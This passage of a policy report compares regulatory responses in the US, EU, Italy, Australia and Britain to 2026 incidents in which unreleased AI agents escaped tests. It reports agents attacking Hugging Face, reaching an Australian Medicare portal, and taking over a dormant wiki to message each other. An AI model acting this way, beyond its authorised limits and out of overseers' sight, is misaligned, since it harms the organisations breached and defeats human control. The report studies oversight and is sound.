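By November, however, the Force was recommending leniency. At a White House meeting, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the threat of penalties might discourage companies from sharing important information. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report on Bloomberg's story, presents the proposal as a shift from threatening AI companies to offering them incentives.

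Reports differ on who would benefit from the liability relief. Shorouk News describes relief meant to encourage AI developers to report incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks, and quotes the task force's concern for organisations that recently "had reasonable protections in place". If Geller's version is right, the advice would protect a victim such as Hugging Face but not a developer such as OpenAI.

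There is a good argument for the version that covers developers, because a company, like an employee, may hide a mistake if it expects punishment. But immunity can also protect a lab that ignored obvious warnings. Under a narrower promise, regulators would not use a prompt report against the company that made it, but the company would still be liable for the harm.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC's demands of 14 October were the first publicly known binding federal act after the Hugging Face disclosure. They are also the hardest step to attribute to the disclosure, because the agency had begun its investigation before the unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The New York Post, which broke the story, reported that the investigation had been under way for months when the FTC confirmed it on 30 September.

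The 90-day interval therefore shows when the FTC first compelled the companies to do something, but it is a weak measure of how quickly the FTC reacted to the attack, because the agency might have sent demands in October even if nothing had happened in July. The attack may have changed what investigators asked for, since the demands cover safety incidents, but the FTC has not explained how it developed its questions.

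CBS News, citing Axios, reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and planned to send demands to third parties later. The investigation also covers METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Such a group may have independent evidence about a lab's models.

The FTC has not published its legal theory, but the statute it enforces suggests that investigators are looking for "deceptive" practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a lab advertised that its agents can't leave a test environment, for example, and its own records showed that they had, investigators would compare the advertisement with the records. They would not have to decide how a lab ought to contain its agents.

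A practice is "unfair" if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to show a false claim, so it could use this test against a lab that had promised nothing about safety. The visa applications would make a weak case, because nobody processed them and no consumer lost anything. The attack on Hugging Face did more damage, but its direct victim was a company.

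Either theory would address public safety only indirectly. A lab could avoid a deception case by describing its weak safeguards honestly, and a dangerous training run may not harm any consumers until it goes badly wrong. Keith notes that the agency has not said whether it has found any violation or what action it might take.

Ferguson is a member of the Force, and he attended the November meeting where officials discussed liability relief while his agency was investigating two of the Accord's signatories. So even if the advice covers AI developers, it is unclear whether he intends to apply it to them.

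### The case for self-policing

The administration's main argument is competition with China. Johnson told reporters on 15 September that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium. When Clayton took charge of the Force, he said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that leading would help the country deal with threats from its adversaries. Kupor argued that rivals would continue to advance if the United States slowed down.

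This argument is stronger against a moratorium than against audits or compulsory reporting. A lab doesn't have to halt development to tell the government that its model has submitted visa applications, and the Force itself demanded such reports. But large compliance costs could slow companies down, so the strength of the argument depends on what a rule requires.

Officials also say the government already has enough power. Trump wrote on 14 September that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. In an interview MeriTalk covered, Kupor pointed to laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. He said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance.

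That check requires staff who can examine an advanced model. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was renamed that autumn to include "Super Intelligence". It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared this would let politics affect the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

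Another argument is that the companies understand their models better than the government does. Trump called the models "very complex" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Republican senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax", but he also wanted the industry to work out its own rules first. He thought Congress could then write some of them into law, with consequences for companies that broke them.

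Critics reply that expertise doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, called for independent testing and strong federal standards instead of letting the industry "do what it wants". Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that as models become more powerful, it is harder to oversee them and to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, companies' knowledge of their own models becomes a less reliable basis for self-policing with each new generation. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Jensen Huang as a chief executive who could not be trusted to police himself. He had signed the Accord for Nvidia weeks before his scandal.

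Some of the companies agree that voluntary measures are not enough. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the only way to make every developer comply was "to mandate it in law". OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summed up the 11 weeks since Amodei's earlier appeal as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The FTC's demands are a partial exception because the companies must answer them, but the demands have not yet led to any penalty.

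David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can afford the fixed cost of audits and assessments while small developers cannot. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying a rule only to the largest companies, as California did with the more demanding requirements in SB 53. But safety advocates warn that smaller models also carry risks, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

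### Why Congress had passed nothing by December

The Hugging Face attack gave Congress a reason to act, but it came less than four months before the midterm elections. By mid-September neither party had agreed on a plan, and some members doubted that Congress needed one. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal that would get a vote. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September, two months after the disclosure, that the window to legislate before the elections was "essentially shut".

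Trump's opposition made Republicans less likely to support a bill. The most comprehensive bipartisan proposal was also unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates because it would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The Accord may have further reduced the pressure to legislate by giving members who opposed legislation a reason to say it was unnecessary, though there is no direct evidence that any bill lost votes because of it.

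Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress in the elections on 3 November. One exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of those voters may have been thinking about data centres' effect on electricity bills, so it is unclear from the poll how many wanted rules on rogue agents. In a September AP-NORC poll that asked more directly about safety, eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

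Later that month, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that, besides working on bills, the caucus plans to assess the causes of AI failures soon after they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. It cannot compel a lab to cooperate, so it will depend on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

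Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto alone. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there are openings for bipartisan laws, but their timing and scope are uncertain. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not settled whether a federal law should override state rules or whether the Senate should create a new AI committee.

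## How do responses differ where an AI law or an active regulator already exists?

Congress had passed no AI safety statute by December 2026, so the FTC used consumer law to approach OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union and California did have statutes covering advanced AI models. But Italy's data protection authority imposed Europe's fastest halt under a general privacy law in 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft.

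### Italy's privacy orders

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante acted under the GDPR, which applies to almost any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whatever technology it uses.

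The leak prompted the order but was not its main subject. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. All of this had been true since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In April the Garante gave OpenAI a list of changes to make. The company added more detailed privacy notices and protections for minors, according to Assodigitale's *Tribunale Roma blocca maxi sanzione Garante Privacy contro OpenAI*, and the service returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

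Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called the Garante's decision to block ChatGPT rushed and thinly reasoned, and thought it missed the fundamental questions that AI raises under the GDPR. A US court had blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium for similar faults. But OpenAI chose to negotiate, so no judge reviewed the Garante's reasoning while the service was off.

The Garante also moved quickly against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had suddenly become popular. On 28 January 2025 it gave the company 20 days to explain what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The order had less effect than the one against OpenAI, because DeepSeek's website remained reachable in Italy. Italy's competition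 authority later achieved more by negotiating. In January 2026 it closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can give false answers.

The Garante's investigation of OpenAI ended in a €15 million fine, announced in December 2024. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* lists four violations: OpenAI failed to report the leak within 72 hours, trained on personal data without a valid legal basis, told users too little and did not verify their ages. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Reuters' *Un tribunal italien annule l'amende de 15 millions d'euros*.

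The court annulled the fine because the wrong country had imposed it, according to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy*. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no recognised base when the leak happened, so any national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognised the company's Irish subsidiary. The judges held that the Garante should then have sent its unfinished case to Dublin, whether or not the violations were already over.

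The ruling did not cancel the 2023 halt, but it limits what Italy could do in a similar crisis today. The Garante would have to rely on Ireland's regulator or use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which lets a national authority impose temporary measures for up to three months. The Garante acted fast in 2023 partly because OpenAI had not yet set up the office that would have put another country's regulator in the lead.

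### The EU AI Act's powers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models, which can pose what the Act calls systemic risks, must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The risks include loss of control and cyber offence, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of a European Commission announcement.

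These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission, acting through the AI Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents 17 days earlier.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information | It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that the developer must provide | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
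| 93 | Tell the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To require risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent |

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) notes that rules on prohibited AI practices became enforceable on the same day. For a lab with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers.

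The European Commission cannot fine a company within days of a crisis, because a regulation in force since 10 August lets companies see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings in writing. The regulation, published on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, also governs how the Commission chooses independent experts and gets technical access to a model.

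The EU has a much clearer legal basis for withdrawing a released model than the US Commerce Department had in June 2026. The AI Act explicitly covers general-purpose models and lists withdrawal and recall among the available measures, whereas the department had to treat a foreigner's use of Claude Fable 5 as an export.

### The requests to AI developers

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how leading developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. A second set of requests concerned copyright and training data. Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI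 companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's requests to 29 August, but Euractiv and Borak had reported them by 26 August. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies received the safety questions and that the Commission had contacted OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. If OpenAI's request went out with the others, the company came under a legal duty to answer no more than 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The FTC's demand came seven weeks later.

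However, the August questions were general. EU legislators had decided in 2024 when enforcement would start, and a new regulator might well have begun with such a survey even if no agent had attacked anyone.

Questions about the incidents themselves came in the autumn, though reports disagree on when. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both labs. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, says the labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says specific questions about the incidents went out on a Friday, which must have been 6 November.

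Euronews and Virkkunen may be describing different letters, because KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says each company received two requests. It says their replies arrived on 24 November. The first binding questions about the incidents came 90 days after the Hugging Face disclosure if Euronews's dates are right, or 113 days after it if Virkkunen's are.

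The Commission may next open a formal investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open one that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Why the Commission began with questions

Virkkunen told ECO that "the first actions are always requests for information." The Act encourages starting this way because the Commission generally needs facts before it can justify an evaluation, and needs an evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a risk.

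The Commission also lacked information, although developers must report serious incidents. Virkkunen said that both labs had filed reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, one OpenAI report concerned a dormant German wiki that the company's agents had taken over in the spring and used for messaging each other. Such reports are due "without undue delay", but a Commission spokesperson would not say when this one had arrived.

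It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another theory, that the incidents show the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that theory some support because it requires developers of the most advanced models to consider risks from development as well as from use. No court has ruled on either theory, and an early halt order would have exposed the AI Office to a lawsuit over its jurisdiction.

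Staffing also limits what the EU's AI Office can do. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office can call on a panel of independent scientists, which held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. These advisers can help interpret evidence, but the office still needs investigators.

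Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warned that formal investigations could raise tensions with the United States. This may have made the Commission more cautious, though nobody has produced direct evidence that it delayed a decision.

The lack of a product to withdraw probably mattered most. OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the attack was over before anyone outside the companies knew about it, so a recall would have protected nobody. The Commission could have asked for stronger containment of future tests, but it would first have had to settle whether the Act covers those tests and find out what had gone wrong. These reasons do not explain why the Commission took roughly three to four months to ask specific questions, since asking a company about an attack it has already admitted requires little evidence.

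### US states: laws written before the attack

The most relevant US law, California's SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, so its 15-day reporting deadline already applied at the time of the Hugging Face attack. But the law probably didn't require a report on the attack, the year's best-known incident, because nobody was hurt. California's first anonymised summary of the reports it receives is due in 2027 and should show how often labs report incidents.

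New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents under the RAISE Act applies only from 1 January 2027. New York and California both rely mainly on civil penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, while New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, which can reveal failures that a company hasn't noticed and so can't report.

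The attack cannot have prompted legislators to propose California's SB 813 and AB 1405. Both measures date from September 2026, two months after the attack, but legislators had introduced them in February 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. The attack may have won the bills votes or affected late amendments, much as the WorldCom scandal helped a bill that Senator Sarbanes had already written. Illinois's SB 315 is also unlikely to have been a response to the attack, because the state's regular legislative session ends in May.

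Some proposals did come after the crisis, including the federal shutdown bill, which appeared seven days after Hugging Face's disclosure but had not become law by December. Only the state measures whose sponsors had started early had a realistic chance of taking effect soon.

### The lawsuits of October 2026

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued separately in its own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Counts of nine states probably include Florida, which had filed the first such state suit in June.

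The eight states that sued, none of which is California, New York or Illinois, relied on general laws, as the Garante had. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal claim for endangering public health. Nebraska also cites its law on designing online services for children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Kris Kobach, Kansas's attorney general, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation.

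The Hugging Face attack was at most a minor cause of these suits. They mainly allege that ChatGPT encouraged users to harm themselves or others, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, but Florida had made similar complaints before the attack. OpenAI told reporters that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving protections such as parental controls.

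One of the remedies the states seek goes much further than consumer protection usually does. They want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays Reuters. A judge who granted this would be regulating the company's research without an agreed test of alignment. The states would also have to connect a research ban to the harm a chatbot caused ordinary users. Clearer safety warnings or changes for younger users would follow more naturally from the evidence.

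### Australia

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during an evaluation gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the model had reached no personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it told the government in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

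Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. Less than two weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to appear. The committee could question OpenAI quickly because it was already holding an inquiry into AI. That week's hearings also covered copyright.

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but now believed it should notify victims even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI had confirmed access to at least five Australian government websites and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Anthropic told the committee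 it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case.

OpenAI also changed its practice without being ordered to. It began to monitor training runs in real time, and it alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 84 days, which are counted from the breach itself, because OpenAI did not know about that breach for much of that time.

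Australia had no AI statute that required an earlier warning. The government set up a taskforce, began reviewing whether the breach had violated existing law, and considered compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said it would support such a duty, although companies often oppose new rules after a scandal. A reporting duty is a much smaller burden on a lab than a halt, and it would give the lab the "clear expectations" that Kwon said he wanted.

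### Britain

Britain has the expertise that the EU's AI Office needs but lacks the office's powers. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was able to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But the institute depends on the labs' cooperation. Britain still has no frontier AI statute, although the government said in 2024 that it would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models. In a crisis, ministers could pass the institute's findings to a regulator with general powers. The data protection authority, for example, can order a company to stop processing personal data, as Italy's did, but only if the failure involved personal data.

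### How the responses compare

The days in the table run from public disclosure. For the EU, that is Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July 2026.

| Case | Law used | First binding step | What the step required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | General privacy law | 10 days | OpenAI had to stop processing Italian users' data |
| EU and OpenAI, 2026 | AI Act | 41 days for general questions, 90 to 113 for questions about incidents | OpenAI had to supply information |
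| Eight US states and OpenAI, 2026 | Consumer protection and nuisance law | None known; the suits await court rulings | Nothing yet |
| Australia and OpenAI, 2026 | No AI statute | None known; hearing in under two weeks | Nothing yet |

Authorities using general laws imposed the fastest halt and made the most ambitious demands, while those using the specialised AI law have so far asked the most relevant questions. The Garante could stop ChatGPT quickly, but it had to object on privacy grounds, which have little to do with whether an agent can escape a test. The AI Office could ask directly about containment and outside evaluation. The eight states have asked for more than either regulator, but still have to persuade judges.

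The comparison cannot show that an AI law makes governments slower, because the incidents were too different. ChatGPT was on the market in Italy and its users were losing control of their data, whereas the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The AI Office's enforcement powers were also only weeks old when it sent its first requests, while the Garante had enforced privacy law for decades. A fairer test would be a serious failure in a model already on the European market, where the Act clearly applies and the Commission could have the model withdrawn.

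The dates also provide little evidence of whether regulation prevents accidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's duties under the AI Act may have made them test more carefully or report incidents they would otherwise have kept quiet, but there is no record of the accidents this prevented, if any. The number of disclosed incidents is not a reliable measure either, because a reporting duty should raise that number even where it makes the models safer.

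## Which powers could a government use in the next crisis, and which are only proposed?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market. As of December 2026, no US federal statute gave officials this power, so they would have to rely on laws about war production, sanctions, fraud and insolvency. The table applies those laws to three hypothetical crises at a US lab.

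| Crisis | Who could act on the first day | Law | What nobody has clear power to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most senior staff leave after a boardroom fight | The SEC could suspend trading in a listed lab's shares, and state attorneys general could question a nonprofit parent | Securities Exchange Act; state charity law | The staff to return, or the board to reverse its decision |
| The lab runs out of money | A bankruptcy judge could hold off creditors, and the Commerce Department could put essential orders first | Bankruptcy Code; Defense Production Act | Investors to keep paying, or an official to take over |
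| An unreleased model exceeds its authorised limits | The FBI could seek a warrant, and Homeland Security could tell civilian agencies to disconnect | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; federal information security law | The lab to stop all training and internal use of the model |

### Most of the senior staff leave

Suppose a lab's directors dismiss the chief executive, and most of its senior researchers and managers resign within two days. A company with publicly traded shares, such as Anthropic, has four business days to report the departure of a director or top executive. This rule covers the chief executive, the finance chief and the best-paid officers, but not a whole research team. The deadline can also fall after a boardroom dispute has ended. If OpenAI had been listed in 2023, its report of Sam Altman's dismissal would have been due on 24 November, three days after the company announced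 his return.

The SEC can act faster by suspending trading in a company's shares for up to 10 business days without a court order. That stops investors from trading on rumours, but the lab's models keep running. An unlisted lab doesn't have a listed company's reporting duties, though it is still illegal for it to deceive its investors.

Most large US companies, including the leading labs, are incorporated in Delaware, where a court can quickly settle who validly holds office. If the directors are too divided to make decisions and the business is in danger, a shareholder can ask the court to appoint a custodian. That remedy for deadlock does not apply when a united board makes a ruinous decision. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives California's attorney general regular access to senior managers, so his office could at least ask questions quickly.

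Nobody could order the staff back to work, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. Federal trade secrets law lets a judge stop them from taking model weights or confidential methods to a rival, but not from taking a new job. The president could not seize the lab on his own authority either. President Truman took over steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no legal power to do so.

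The most important safety gap is that no federal official has to check whether the remaining staff can still run the models securely. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift at a power plant.

### A lab runs out of money

Suppose a lab can't pay for computing while hospitals use its models to summarise patient records and federal agencies use them to process claims. The lab would probably file for reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. As soon as it files, an automatic stay stops most creditors from collecting their debts. A cloud provider generally can't cancel its contract just because the lab has filed, but it can insist on payment for new services.

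The lab's managers normally stay in charge, and a judge hears urgent requests within a day or two. The most important request would be for permission to borrow, since new lenders can be repaid before older creditors. If nobody will lend, the case may become a Chapter 7 liquidation. A trustee then sells the assets and may run the business only for a limited period, with the court's permission.

The hospitals would have little protection. With the judge's approval, the lab could abandon their contracts and leave them to claim damages alongside other creditors. The Bankruptcy Code lets a customer that has licensed intellectual property keep using it after the supplier goes bankrupt. That helps a hospital with software on its own computers, but not one that sends questions to a remote model, because it has no copy to keep using.

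The Defense Production Act of 1950 could help for a while. It lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before others. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. In March 2020 President Trump used the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. The Commerce Department could similarly try to give hospitals and agencies priority over other customers in using a model.

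But an order of this kind doesn't pay a lab's debts, and a company can't fill it without chips, electricity and staff. The Act also authorises loans and purchases to expand production, but Congress would have to fund them, and most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them. Agencies could act sooner by switching to another lab's model, because procurement rules allow purchases without full competition in urgent cases. A hospital would first have to test whether the replacement made different mistakes.

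### What a bank receivership has that a bankruptcy lacks

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, officials took control within a day of the run and reopened it under new management the following Monday. Banks have a separate system for handling failures because ordinary bankruptcy is too slow for depositors. The Dodd-Frank Act extended a version of that system to other large financial companies, but not to technology companies.

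| What continuity requires | Failing bank | Failing AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| A plan made in advance | The largest banks must file plans for their own orderly closure | No federal law requires one |
| Someone to take over | The FDIC becomes receiver the same day | Existing managers stay unless a judge appoints a trustee |
| Money to keep operating | An insurance fund that banks pay into | New lenders, if there are any |
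| Control of the main assets | The FDIC takes over assets and records by law | Model weights remain the company's property until a sale |

An official who took custody of the weights would also need the software that runs the model, thousands of chips, and the classifiers and monitoring that keep it safe to restore the hospitals' service. Without those safeguards, the official might be responsible for a more dangerous product than the one the lab sold.

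Software customers sometimes reduce a similar risk through escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier fails. An escrow copy of a frontier model would give thieves another target. A standby contract with the cloud company that already hosts the model might be safer. It would be paid for in advance and cover only essential customers for a few weeks.

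In a bankruptcy sale, the best offer for the model weights may come from a buyer who can't protect them. The president can block a foreign takeover on national security grounds, and export controls still apply in bankruptcy. The Bankruptcy Code provides for an ombudsman when a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal data in breach of its privacy policy, as happened with the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2025, but it has no equivalent for model weights.

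The government also lacks people who could run an AI lab. The FDIC has closed more than 500 banks since 2008, but staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate models and have never had to keep one running.

Congress has already written special insolvency rules for railways, an industry outside finance. A trustee always takes over a bankrupt railway, chosen from a list supplied by the Transportation Secretary, and the court must consider the public interest as well as the creditors'. Similar rules for AI labs would need less public money than deposit insurance. They could still encourage labs to take financial risks if the labs expected the government to keep them operating, and they would be unnecessary if customers could switch models within days.

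### An unreleased model exceeds its limits

The last crisis resembles the attack on Hugging Face, except that the lab has not yet regained control. A model under test is inside another company's servers, and the lab says it needs more time before shutting everything down.

The FBI could investigate under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that any person intended what an AI agent did, but a search warrant requires only probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. In 2021 a court let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of private computers whose owners had not yet removed it. The FBI could also use a warrant to seize particular servers, but that would not necessarily stop a model with copies in several data centres.

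The Department of Homeland Security could order civilian agencies to disconnect from the lab, as it ordered them to remove the Russian company Kaspersky's software in 2017. This would protect government networks but wouldn't require the lab to do anything. The Commerce Department's "is informed" letters are the quickest way to act on the lab directly, but they would mainly cut off its foreign staff.

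The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is broader but poorly suited to a crisis at an AI company. It lets the president block property and prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Act would therefore suit the theft of model weights by a foreign government better than a failed test in California. It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A lab would probably argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges will limit how broadly presidents can interpret it.

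The FTC could ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction. It would need reason to believe that a company is breaking, or is about to break, a law the agency enforces, and the judge would weigh the agency's chance of winning against the harm on each side. In fraud cases, judges have granted the FTC's requests to freeze a company's assets and appoint a receiver to run the company. The FTC is therefore one of the few federal bodies that could obtain something like a receivership for a lab. But it would have to link the escape to an unfair or deceptive practice, which is hard if the model has no customers and the company made no false promise.

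Officials could more easily demand information. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but a president could issue another if the Act's powers were in force. A publicly traded lab would also have to disclose a cyberattack publicly within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors.

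Preparation for such an emergency has focused on sharing information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024 and published a playbook for voluntary cooperation in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan that July told agencies to add AI to their incident response plans. These measures help officials know whom to call, but don't give them the legal power to stop the model.

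### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on 23 July 2026, addresses that gap most directly. It would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Homeland Security Secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

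TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists events that could lead to a shutdown order, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company without a working kill switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine would equal a fifth of daily revenue for a lab earning $36.5 billion a year.

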